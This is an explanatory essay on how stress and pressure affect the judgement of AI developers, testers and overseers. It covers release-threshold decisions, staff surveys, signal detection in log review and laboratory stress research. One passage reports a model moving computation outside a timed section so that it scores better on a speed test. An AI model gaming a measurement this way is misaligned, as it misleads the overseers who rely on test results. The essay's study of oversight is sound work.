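# Psychological pressure on people who build and oversee powerful AI, and its effects on their judgement

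## Which decisions depend on human judgement in AI development, and what can pressure do to them?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems rely on people to judge whether those systems are safe enough to use. Software runs most of the tests, but people decide what the results mean, whether a system may take a risky step, and whether anyone outside the company should get access to it. They often make these decisions quickly, under secrecy rules, and about systems that outperform them at parts of the work they are checking. Psychologists have long studied how such conditions affect judgement, mostly in laboratories and in other high-stakes jobs. Few have studied AI developers, so conclusions about them rest largely on evidence from those other settings.

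### The people and their decisions

Researchers train the models and design experiments on them. Safety testers probe a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Monitors read records of what AI agents have done or propose to do. An agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps, such as rewriting a program, with little supervision. Executives decide what the company does with the models and the findings. An *overseer* is anyone who checks an AI system's work or behaviour and can approve, correct or stop it. The term describes a role more than a person, since someone can both use a system and oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and also overrules it. The paper describes oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the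 risk, decides whether to intervene, does so if needed, and then monitors again.

Four decisions in this work depend heavily on judgement:

- Whether a test result shows danger. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers set the test up badly. A high score can be just as misleading. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, timed how fast Claude Mythos Preview could make a training program run, the model moved the computation into a part of the program that the clock did not cover.
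- Whether to approve an agent's action, for instance a change to shared code that the overseer did not write and may only half understand.
- Whether to make a model available, inside or outside the company that built it. This is the *release decision*.
- Whether to report a concern to a colleague, a manager or an outside body, usually on incomplete evidence and at some cost to the person who speaks up.

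These decisions require more than the authority to stop a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change what happens, understand enough to know when to change it, carry through on what they decide, and want to reduce the risk. Pressure can weaken the last three even when causal power is unaffected. For example, someone with a working stop button but only forty seconds per case has little chance to understand whether to use it.

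### A threshold decision that rested on a survey

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows that important safety decisions can depend on human judgement even at a company that tests its models extensively. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for catastrophic risks, required it to determine whether the model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. If the model could, Anthropic had to document its case that it had found and reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, an internal stress-testing team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the determination.

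Anthropic had built a set of automated research tasks to make this easy. A model that failed them was clearly short of the threshold. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, its best run reached a 427-fold speedup, and Anthropic equates 300-fold with about 40 hours of expert work. Passing does not prove that a model can do a researcher's job, which includes long and ambiguous projects that the tasks left out. It does mean that the tests could no longer rule the possibility out. Anthropic fell back on qualitative impressions and on a survey of 16 technical staff, with no result fixed in advance that would count as a pass. (The same document also discloses that staff used the model to debug its own tests under time pressure.)

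The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to the surrounding tools, the model could more likely than not replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven respondents said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Some of the last five had given other answers that didn't fit well with this one, so Anthropic asked all five to clarify. It reported that each had judged the model against an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and the headline result became 0 of 16.

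*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, raises several objections to the survey. The most serious is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning below 50%, so a respondent who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR also noted that the survey's title and wording presented it as a way to rule out the threshold, and doubted that employees can estimate such things accurately at all. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly answered the question. METR (2026) says in its published summary that Anthropic had miscounted a missing response as a negative one.

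In its follow-up, Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers implied more risk, so the count of worried respondents could fall but not rise. If one of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, the follow-up would not have caught it. The procedure favoured the more convenient answer even without any bad faith, and METR, which saw summaries of the exchanges, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

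None of this shows that the decision was wrong. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, although it based this largely on its own measurements and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation. Anthropic had also committed to writing a report on the model's potential for sabotage whether or not the model crossed the threshold, which made a mistake less harmful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model could be released under the existing safeguards, but that Anthropic's system for deciding this had broken down and other companies' systems were worse.

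Reliance on judgement has since grown. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so within three months. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower those numbers, but this time it did not hold one. It described its conclusion as a qualitative judgement by the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a basis that was hard to explain to others. For the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic no longer ran the old research tasks. It used some quantitative measures, including a new test built from problems its engineers had solved, but named its staff's daily experience of working with the model as the most significant factor. It also repeated that it was less confident in rating this risk as low than it had been in earlier reports.

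### Pressure, strain and bias

*Pressure* here means anything in a person's situation that makes it harder to weigh the evidence or that rewards one answer over another, such as a launch date or a room full of colleagues who have already made up their minds. *Time pressure* is one kind, in which a person has less time than they need to weigh the evidence fully. It depends on the task, so an hour is more than enough to review a ten-line change but far too little to review a month of agent logs.

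People respond differently to pressure depending on how long it lasts. *Acute stress* is the body's and mind's reaction to a threat or demand over minutes to hours, such as the racing heart of someone monitoring an AI agent who sees it copying files it should not touch. *Chronic strain* is the cumulative effect of demands that continue for weeks or longer without enough recovery. *Burnout* can follow prolonged strain at work, and combines exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness. Experimenters can induce acute stress in an afternoon but cannot ethically cause burnout in volunteers, so knowledge of chronic strain comes mostly from surveys and from following people at work.

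Two errors of reasoning are very common in oversight. *Automation bias* is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Confirmation bias* is seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. They reinforce each other when the system has a good record. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of people judging an AI system's output, describes the difficulty of judging a system known to be right most of the time but not always. Trusting it is usually correct, but the habit of trusting it leads people to miss its errors. The aim is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is harder than *deference*, which means adopting another's answer in place of one's own judgement.

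*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, cites psychological research that finds individual, motivational, organisational and contextual causes of automation bias, as well as design flaws. Better screens and warnings alone will therefore not remove it. The organisation that uses the system controls many of these causes through staffing, workload and incentives, but the Act requires the company that provides the system to make overseers aware of the bias.

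Testers can make good or bad decisions whether they are frightened or relaxed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives a small illustration. Thirty-six people completed short Python tasks with a coding agent while a watch recorded heart and breathing signals. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, and none of the bodily signals reliably distinguished the defects they resolved from those they missed. The experiment did not try to stress participants, so it does not show how real distress would affect them. It does suggest that an overseer's bodily state is a poor measure of the quality of their oversight, and that a company cannot learn whether its reviewers are catching problems by asking how they feel.

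### Discrimination, threshold and calibration

Pressure could impair judgement in different ways. Gaube and colleagues model monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person picks out cases with a real problem from those without one. The model separates *discrimination*, how well the person tells the two apart, from the *decision threshold*, how much evidence the person requires before raising an alarm or overruling a system.

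Suppose a reviewer reads 1,010 agent logs, of which 1,000 are harmless and 10 record something harmful. The reviewer catches 80% of the harmful logs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, so they find 8 harmful logs, miss 2 and raise 50 false alarms. Only 8 of the 58 flags, about one in seven, point to a real problem. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because this reviewer classifies about 95% of the logs correctly, while someone who flagged nothing would classify about 99% correctly.

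Now imagine that each log leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Harmful logs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer flags every log above some cutoff. If suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, discrimination is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, which psychologists write as d′:

d′ = z(share of harmful logs caught) − z(share of harmless logs flagged)

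The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For this reviewer, d′ = 0.842 − (−1.645) = 2.49. Moving the cutoff changes both percentages but not d′. If the reviewer gets worse at telling cases apart, the two curves move closer together and d′ falls.

| Reviewer | Harmful logs found, of 10 | False alarms, of 1,000 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 50 | 2.49 |
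| Higher threshold | 5.6 | 10 | 2.49 |
| Lower threshold | 8.9 | 100 | 2.49 |
| Poorer discrimination | 6 | 120 | 1.43 |

A manager who learns only that a reviewer now finds about 6 in 10 harmful logs, averaged over many batches, cannot tell why. The reviewer may still see the difference between harmful and harmless logs but have started to demand more proof, in which case false alarms will have dropped to about 10. Or the reviewer may be too tired to see the difference, in which case false alarms may have more than doubled. Asking for more caution would help if the reviewer's threshold for flagging logs is too high, but with a tired reviewer it would do little except produce even more false alarms.

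A high threshold can be right, depending on how common harmful logs are and how bad each kind of error is. If harmless logs outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, the starting threshold in the table minimises expected harm when a miss is about 37 times as bad as a false alarm. The higher threshold would make sense only if a miss were about 7 times as bad. Changing how reviewers weigh these errors is probably one of the main ways pressure affects their judgement. Near a deadline, each false alarm takes an hour the reviewer does not have, while the harm from a miss comes later and often falls on someone else. A reviewer can therefore adopt the higher threshold without deciding that harmful logs matter less. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived downsides of errors and interventions among the factors that shape how overseers interpret what they see.

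*Calibration* is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. People can easily misjudge how confident to be, even when they know the relevant numbers. The reviewer in the example catches 80% of harmful logs, so they might feel 80% sure that a flagged log is harmful, when the correct figure is 14%. Poor calibration leads to bad decisions because people rely on their confidence to decide whether to keep looking, ask a colleague or sign off.

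In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. Participants missed 43 silent defects, and for 34 of these they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Halfway through, the experimenters showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then resolved 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36, but their average confidence in solutions that still contained one was 3.9, compared with 4.1 before. The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working on single functions, so the exact rates are weak evidence about professional testers at an AI company.

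## How much strain do AI developers and testers report, and is it unusual?

The *Financial Times* reported on 22 September 2026 that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had gone on sick leave because of stress. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. According to *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the report attributed low morale and burnout at the institute to tight schedules for testing unreleased models and worry about the technology's rapid progress. The Ukrainian news site Babel adds that the employees were receiving psychological help and that four other people described how testing deadlines affected staff. A former employee told the *Financial Times* that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump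 in capabilities. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly described similar problems.

This is the most direct evidence of strain among people who test advanced AI, and it comes from people close to the work, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so if "several" means five, fewer than one in twenty went on leave. Neither summary includes the period this covers. Whether that is a lot depends on how often people in comparable British jobs take stress leave. People who talk to journalists about their workplace are also more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it.

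Other reports concern fear more than strain. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quotes Hieu Pham, then at OpenAI, who wrote in February that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". In September, Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) described months of conversations with dozens of people inside AI companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. Fear of extinction and exhaustion can each occur without the other. Departures are also hard to interpret as evidence of strain. Kommersant lists moral fatigue, psychological strain and doubts about safety as reasons that researchers gave for leaving, but a person who resigns in protest may not be worn out.

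Press reports in August 2026 also described 90-hour weeks at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is almost 13 hours a day with no day off. Such reports tend to pick out the longest weeks, though, and a few people working 90 hours before a launch would be a different problem from a whole company doing so all year.

### A survey of people who work on large risks

The most detailed figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the psychology website Clearer Thinking, presented on the 80,000 Hours podcast. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to work on major global problems. Respondents chose from a list the psychological challenges they faced in their work, and the median respondent picked six. The most common was difficulty switching off from work, at 68%, followed by impostor syndrome (the fear of not being good enough for one's job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt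 at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Of the respondents, 52% said their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

Few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg thinks people were struggling, but not severely enough for a diagnosis, which sounds more like chronic strain than illness.

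The sample was small and broad. The podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, put it at about 80 people in a written summary, while Greenberg said 60 to 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most respondents were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on AI safety, other risks to humanity's survival, animal welfare, and building effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The headline percentages combine all these groups, so they don't separate people who test AI models for dangerous abilities from, for example, campaigners against factory farming.

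Clearer Thinking recruited participants through an open post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The post announced a survey about the psychological challenges of high-impact work, open to people who were doing such work or had left it. People who have struggled have more reason to answer such an invitation than those who haven't.

This kind of self-selection can change the result a great deal. Suppose that difficulties hurt the effectiveness of only 30% of the people who saw the invitation, and that those people were two and a half times as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey result would then be about 52%, the figure Greenberg's team found. If affected people were instead half as likely to respond, perhaps because they were exhausted, the same 52% would imply a true rate of about 68%. Ordinary sampling error is a smaller problem, with a margin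 of about 11 percentage points either way for 80 people chosen at random.

The wording of the question also affects the results. Greenberg noted that burnout means different things to different people, from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function. Researchers who use a standard burnout scale require more than a single ticked answer, and usually find lower rates. Loosely worded questions produce high numbers in the general workforce as well. MedTech Spectrum's *U.S. Workforce in Mental Health Crisis Driven by AI Anxiety* reports a survey by Modern Health, a company that sells mental health services to employers, in which 84% of American employees said burnout affected their productivity at least slightly. That figure makes 52% look less remarkable, but it does not show that AI safety workers are better off than other people, because "at least slightly" is a much lower bar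 than "at least moderately".

I therefore think the survey is good evidence that many people in this community have trouble resting and believe this harms their work, but I wouldn't rely on its exact percentages.

### Software developers who answer for AI's work

Two 2026 studies look at strain that comes from the work itself. Both concern software professionals who use AI tools, mostly at ordinary companies. Their situation resembles that of an overseer at an AI company who must approve an agent's change to shared code.

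Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a Danish company with 1,200 employees. The company builds software for public health, government administration and taxation, where failures can have legal or safety consequences. It had begun a company-wide push to use AI about a year earlier. The researchers identified five psychological costs:

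- anxiety about being accountable for the AI's output
- disruption to people's identity as skilled craftspeople
- loss of meaning and satisfaction
- heavier workload and mental effort
- distress about an uncertain future

The first of these bears most directly on oversight. Developers learn how a function works by writing it, so when an AI tool writes it for them, they have to learn this afterwards, and they are still accountable if the function fails. Alami and colleagues found little opposition to AI among the people they interviewed, and some of those who reported strain were heavy users, so dislike of the tools does not explain it.

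Managers made the strain worse by introducing a five-level "maturity model" before the company had finished its full internal policy on AI. Employees rated their use of AI against the model, and managers wanted them to reach the upper levels. Employees therefore felt pressure to hand over more work to AI before they knew exactly what the company allowed. Alami and colleagues recommend keeping expectations about AI use separate from measuring individuals, and counting verification as real work.

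Volunteers for the interviews contacted the director of the company's AI programme, who was one of the 21 participants. The researchers kept participants anonymous to everyone else in the company, but people with the harshest opinions of the programme may still have hesitated to come forward. Nineteen of the 21 had at least ten years' experience in the industry, and so had formed their habits and professional identities before generative AI existed. The study can show what these strains are like and how they arise, but not how many developers experience them.

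A larger study, *Technostress in the Age of AI* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), covered many more workplaces in less depth. It analysed written answers from 121 software professionals in 26 countries, most of them recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Technostress is strain from using and adapting to new technology. The researchers asked participants to describe an experience, "if any", in which AI had made their work harder, then sorted the answers into themes. One answer could fall under several themes.

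Sixty-three people described software that had become harder to understand, control or maintain, and 59 described extra work, often checking. One said that reviewing and debugging AI-generated code was often more mentally exhausting than writing it from scratch. Another complained of being given more work and less time because "now my bosses think I can finish everything much faster". On a separate question about technical work, 22 people said they had less ownership of the code or less control over it but were still responsible for the result.

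Thirteen people reported no difficulty on the first question, and some of them said AI had made their jobs easier. Because people were asked to recall something bad, the 59 and 63 overstate how much AI troubles developers from day to day. The 22 may undercount those who have lost some control, because people had to bring that up without being asked about it directly. De Souza Santos and colleagues describe their results as preliminary patterns in an unrepresentative sample, which seems right to me.

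I find the overlap between the two studies more informative than the counts. In interviews at one Danish company and written answers from 26 countries, people describe checking more work, understanding less of it and carrying the same responsibility as before. Developers at AI companies probably experience this too, since they also use AI to write code. But the comparison is limited because a tester can check a tax system against its requirements, whereas someone who evaluates a new model may have no agreed description of a safe result. Some testers also face the strain of spending their days imitating malicious users, which neither study covers. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues discuss this risk to mental health in *When Testing AI Tests Us*.

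### Catastrophic risk or ordinary job pressure?

People who have discussed Greenberg's survey disagree about what causes the strain. One explanation is the subject of the work. Rodriguez spoke to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. They described patients in a constant, low-grade state of emergency, who check the news compulsively and feel unable to stop working. On this view, people who believe that a mistake could contribute to human extinction have a worry that most office workers don't, and they can't leave it at work.

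The other explanation is the job. Zsolt Kelly Bene argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that early careers in AI safety resemble early careers in academia, with long hours, competition for status and few secure positions. Universities have produced high rates of distress for decades without any help from the end of the world. Bene's comparison draws on several studies of academics, including surveys by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 PhD students and about 7,600 postdoctoral researchers. The figures look similar at first:

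| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Rest and boundaries | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns (*Nature*) |
| Impostor feelings | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students had them frequently |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry about work | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms (nine studies combined) |
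| Loneliness | 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in the Berlin area were severely or very severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving over work-related mental health (*Nature*) |

Each row of the table compares two different measures. Ranking work–life balance among one's top five concerns is different from being unable to stop thinking about work, and a person can worry about their job without having clinically significant anxiety. The gap in anxiety, 54% for people working on large risks against 17% for PhD students, might disappear or even reverse under a stricter measure, because Greenberg found that very few of his respondents had a clinical disorder. The table casts doubt on the claim that AI safety workers are unusually distressed, but it can't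 establish that the two groups are equally distressed.

A good reply to Bene is that academia is notorious for low pay and for producing more PhDs than it has jobs for. If AI safety is better funded and its workers still report similar distress, something else must be adding to their distress, and catastrophic risk is the obvious candidate.

Bene responds that many AI safety jobs are also insecure. Self-described AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time jobs in 2025, by one estimate, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships last only a few months and the job estimate is probably low, but they suggest that many people are passing through temporary posts. Among 647 former fellows of nine programmes, 21.5% had taken more than one such fellowship. One programme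 followed up 18 people five months after their extended fellowships ended and found that three were unemployed.

I think this answer works for fellows and for researchers who live from grant to grant, but much less well for permanent staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, who are closest to the release decisions. Any strain they have is more likely to come from hours, deadlines and competition, or from the subject itself. An average over the whole field would hide this difference.

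The two explanations also overlap. Someone who believes the next two years will decide humanity's future has a reason to work on Sundays, and a manager who believes it has a reason to ask them to. According to Kommersant's account, the former AISI employee quoted in the *Financial Times* said that believing you work on the world's most important problem can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and style of management. In that case, the catastrophic stakes cause strain through long hours and bad management, which an employer can change without settling how dangerous AI is.

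This work may also attract anxious people. Greenberg describes himself as a lifelong worrier, and expects high rates of worry among people who feel morally responsible for such problems. Some respondents to the survey said that starting concrete work had reduced the anxiety they already felt. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish them from people whose jobs made them anxious.

### What a fair comparison would need

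The most useful comparison group would be inside the same companies. For example, a study could compare two teams at one developer with similar pay, contracts and seniority, where one tests whether models can help make biological weapons and the other tests whether a coding product works for customers. If the subject matter is the main cause of strain, the first team should report more of it even when both work the same hours. If deadlines and hours cause most of the strain, the gap should be small, and both teams should report more strain before a launch.

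If the weapons testers work longer because they believe the stakes are higher, comparing only people with equal hours would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. It would be better to report the gap both with and without adjusting for hours. The difference between the two results would roughly show how much of the burden comes through overwork.

Comparing AI developers with a second group, software engineers at fast-growing companies outside AI, would show whether they differ from other people in demanding technical jobs. Fellows and grant-funded researchers could be compared with machine-learning PhD students and postdocs on contracts of similar length, who would be a closer match than academics in general.

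Every group should answer the same established questionnaire. The researchers should invite everyone on a staff list, under a neutral title such as "working conditions", and report how many declined. They should include people on sick leave and people who have recently left, since a survey of only those still at work misses the worst cases. Measuring people when they start the job and again a year later would help separate the effects of the work from the traits of the people who choose it.

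Such a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 40% at the usual level of statistical significance. With a little over 90 in each, it could reliably detect only a gap as wide as that between 50% and 30%. No single institute the size of AISI could supply enough testers for the first comparison, so several companies would have to cooperate. Another open survey of the community would also rely on self-selection. For example, Rethink Wellbeing, which runs group mental health programmes, opened a survey on mental health and productivity to help decide which programmes to build in 2026, but it invited effective altruists who care about doing their best work and staying well.

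### Strain and the quality of decisions

Even a perfect comparison of strain would not show whether strained people make worse decisions. Kommersant asserts that rushed schedules burn out specialists and make checking less reliable. This is plausible, but the article gives no count of missed problems or mistaken approvals. Alami and colleagues and de Souza Santos and colleagues recorded what developers said about their work, but neither team compared the errors of strained and unstrained reviewers.

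In Greenberg's survey, 52% said that their difficulties at least moderately hurt their effectiveness or productivity, which is the closest thing to a measure of performance. That answer could come from a tired tester who completes half as many tests as usual, but does each one properly and says which are missing. This delays a release decision or leaves a visible gap in the evidence, which an executive can take into account. The same answer could come from a tester who keeps up the pace by accepting the first plausible explanation for a strange result, and so gives the executive a complete set of results, some of which are wrong.

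A company cannot simply ask its testers whether stress has affected their judgement. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants gave high confidence ratings to most of the solutions in which they had missed a defect. Testers could also be wrong when they say that stress has not affected their judgement, or when they blame it for errors they would have made anyway. To find out, researchers have to give people cases with known answers and vary the pressure they are under.

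## What does stress do to judgement?

Psychologists have long compared how people perform with and without stress, mostly by giving university students memory tests and gambles. The results are therefore more informative about the mental abilities an overseer needs than about the overseer's decisions. The better evidence on lost sleep and on strain that lasts weeks comes from hospitals and other workplaces.

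### From alarm to recovery

Suppose someone monitoring an AI agent notices that it is copying files it should not touch. Within seconds, the person's nervous system signals the adrenal glands to release adrenaline, which raises heart rate and blood pressure. In the brain, a small cluster of cells called the locus coeruleus releases more noradrenaline, which strengthens the response to striking information and dampens most other activity.

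A slower hormonal response starts at about the same time. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. *No changes in triple network engagement following (combined) noradrenergic and glucocorticoid stimulation* (Lipka, Rosada and colleagues, 2023) reports that cortisol reaches the brain 15 to 30 minutes after the noradrenaline and at first works alongside it. After about an hour, noradrenaline has returned to normal, while cortisol has built up enough to occupy a second type of receptor and change which genes brain cells switch on. These later effects can last hours to days. Cortisol also suppresses its own release, which helps end the response.

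*The Stress Response Is Adaptive in a Context- and State-Dependent Manner* (Krugers and Joëls, 2025) connects these phases with different styles of thinking. In the first 15 minutes, people are vigilant, focus on whatever stands out and fall back on simple strategies. After more than an hour, they become better at flexible, goal-directed thinking. If this is right, the monitor at 3:05 would be quick to spot another suspicious file but less able to work out an unfamiliar explanation for it. The same person would think more flexibly when writing the incident report at 5:00.

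Krugers and Joëls draw mainly on experiments with male animals, and the human evidence only partly fits their account. Lipka and colleagues gave 165 healthy men either a placebo or drugs that raise noradrenaline, cortisol or both, and scanned their brains two hours later. They expected connectivity to rise in the network involved in cognitive control and fall in the one involved in alertness, but found no change in either. A 2026 review, *How the Acute Psychosocial Stress Response Ends*, still describes the evidence on how brain networks recover as preliminary.

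### How laboratories induce stress

The best-known procedure for inducing stress in the lab is the Trier Social Stress Test, which combines a mock job interview with mental arithmetic. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* (Buckert, Schwieren and colleagues, 2014) used a version for groups of four. Each participant spent two minutes arguing that they were the best candidate for their dream job, then counted backwards aloud, for example from 2,034 in steps of 17. A man and a woman in white coats watched without reacting, two cameras filmed, and participants didn't know when their turn would come. The control group read quietly and did sums on paper that nobody checked. Yet 29 of the 55 people in the stress group showed no marked rise in cortisol.

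In the cold pressor test, participants hold a hand or arm in near-freezing water for up to three minutes, while the control group uses lukewarm water. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) note in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* that this test produces a weaker stress response than the Trier test. Some laboratories therefore add a camera and an unfriendly observer.

A few minutes of cold water or embarrassment is much milder than a serious security incident, so laboratory results may understate the effects of severe stress. They could also overstate the harm, because in most of these experiments the stressor has nothing to do with the task that follows. For example, a student gives a humiliating speech and then plays a lottery. An overseer's stress often comes from the case they are judging. If stress draws attention towards its source, as one common theory holds,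 it would distract the student from the lottery but might help the overseer concentrate on the agent.

### Memory, flexibility and habit

Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, combined 51 studies with 2,486 participants. Executive functions are the abilities people use to plan and to control their own thinking. The table gives the effect of stress as Hedges' g, the difference between the stressed and unstressed groups in standard deviations. A negative value means stressed people did worse.

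| Ability | Effect of stress (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory (holding and updating information) | −0.20 | −0.33 to −0.06 |
| Cognitive flexibility (switching between rules) | −0.30 | −0.58 to −0.02 |
| Cognitive inhibition (ignoring distracting information) | −0.21 | −0.38 to −0.04 |
| Response inhibition (holding back an automatic action) | +0.30 | +0.02 to +0.57 |

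These are small effects. A g of −0.20 means that the average stressed participant scored higher than about 42% of the unstressed group. The effect on working memory was larger, −0.30, on tasks that required people to remember a lot, and −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, on the rest. Stress may therefore do very little to an overseer's work when they are checking a ten-line change, but it could impair their work more when they have to remember what an agent did forty steps earlier.

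The result for flexibility matters for oversight too, because a reviewer who has blamed a strange result on a logging fault must be able to drop that explanation when new evidence contradicts it. Only six studies with 280 participants support it, though, and the interval almost reaches zero. The apparent improvement in response inhibition is even less certain, because it depends on a disputed classification of tasks. Dang (2017), in a commentary also called *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had misclassified some of the tasks. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the classification followed earlier research.

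Shields and colleagues also found that working memory got worse as more time passed after the stressor, which counts against the two-phase account. Cortisol pills did follow the expected pattern, impairing working memory at first and slightly improving it after more than an hour. But people whose cortisol rose more under stress did not do reliably worse, so cortisol cannot explain stress's whole effect. The apparent effect of delay may not be real, because studies with different delays also differed in how carefully they excluded other influences. Until someone resolves this, a company should not assume that its staff think clearly again an hour after an incident.

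With an average effect this small, it is unsurprising that some experiments find none. In *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress*, for example, stress raised cortisol but did not change working memory.

The evidence that stress pushes people into habits is weaker. In experiments by Schwabe and Wolf (2009, 2010), participants learned which symbols brought chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Unstressed people mostly stopped choosing the food they no longer wanted, while stressed people kept choosing it, apparently out of habit. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments, with 80 and 95 people. This time the unstressed participants also kept choosing the unwanted food, so the replications didn't reproduce the original result, but they weren't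 a fair test of the claim either.

Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, did run a fair test. They put about half of their 129 participants under stress, then trained everyone for 784 trials to press a particular key for each picture. Later they asked for a different key. The old training should have slowed people down or caused errors, and more so under stress if stress favours habit, but stress made no difference. The experiments give little support to the idea that a frightened reviewer will click "approve" out of habit.

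### Risk and reward

An earlier review, *Risk and Reward Are Processed Differently in Decisions Made Under Stress*, described the effects of stress on decisions as consistent. Stress seemed to make people chase rewards and neglect losses, and to make men take more risks. But Lüpken, Schnitzler and Kalenscher (2025) call the effects "often complex and somewhat unreliable".

*Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 datasets with a total of 1,829 participants. Stressed people made slightly more choices that were risky, reward-seeking or disadvantageous, with an average difference of 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 in games where chasing rewards loses money and 0.01 in other games. This pattern fits poor judgement better than a general taste for risk, because someone who liked risk more would take more risks in both kinds of game.

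Later null results make even this small effect less certain. Sokol-Hessner, Raio and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress does not affect risky monetary decision-making*, tested 120 people on two separate days. On each day, a participant put an arm in either icy or lukewarm water and then made 150 choices between a coin-flip gamble and a sure amount, for real money. Most earlier experiments had only counted how often people gambled. That count mixes up several things, since a person may gamble less because they dislike risk, because they hate losing or because they are choosing carelessly. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues separated these with a model. An amount of money x has the subjective value

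u(x) = x^ρ for a gain, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for a loss,

where ρ captures the person's attitude to risk and λ is how much more heavily they weigh losses than gains. Each value counts in proportion to its probability. The chance of taking the gamble is then

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ[u(gamble) − u(sure amount)])),

where a higher μ means more consistent choices. Stress left all three almost unchanged: ρ was 0.92 with and without stress, λ was 2.19 with stress and 2.22 without, and μ was 25.8 against 25.9. The confidence intervals rule out an average change in loss aversion of more than about 13% in either direction. The experiment could also detect real changes, because on the second day participants had become more loss averse (2.57) and more consistent (34.3).

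Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, reached a similar result in a preregistered study of 194 people using the Trier test. This is an important check on the earlier null result, because the cold water used there might be too mild a stressor. (Parslow and Rose state that the plain cold pressor test does not raise cortisol, but Sokol-Hessner and colleagues measured a clear rise.) Parslow and Rose also list 16 earlier experiments, of which five found no significant effect. Most of the others found that stress increased or decreased risk-taking only under particular conditions, such as among men, for losses, or at a certain time after the stressor.

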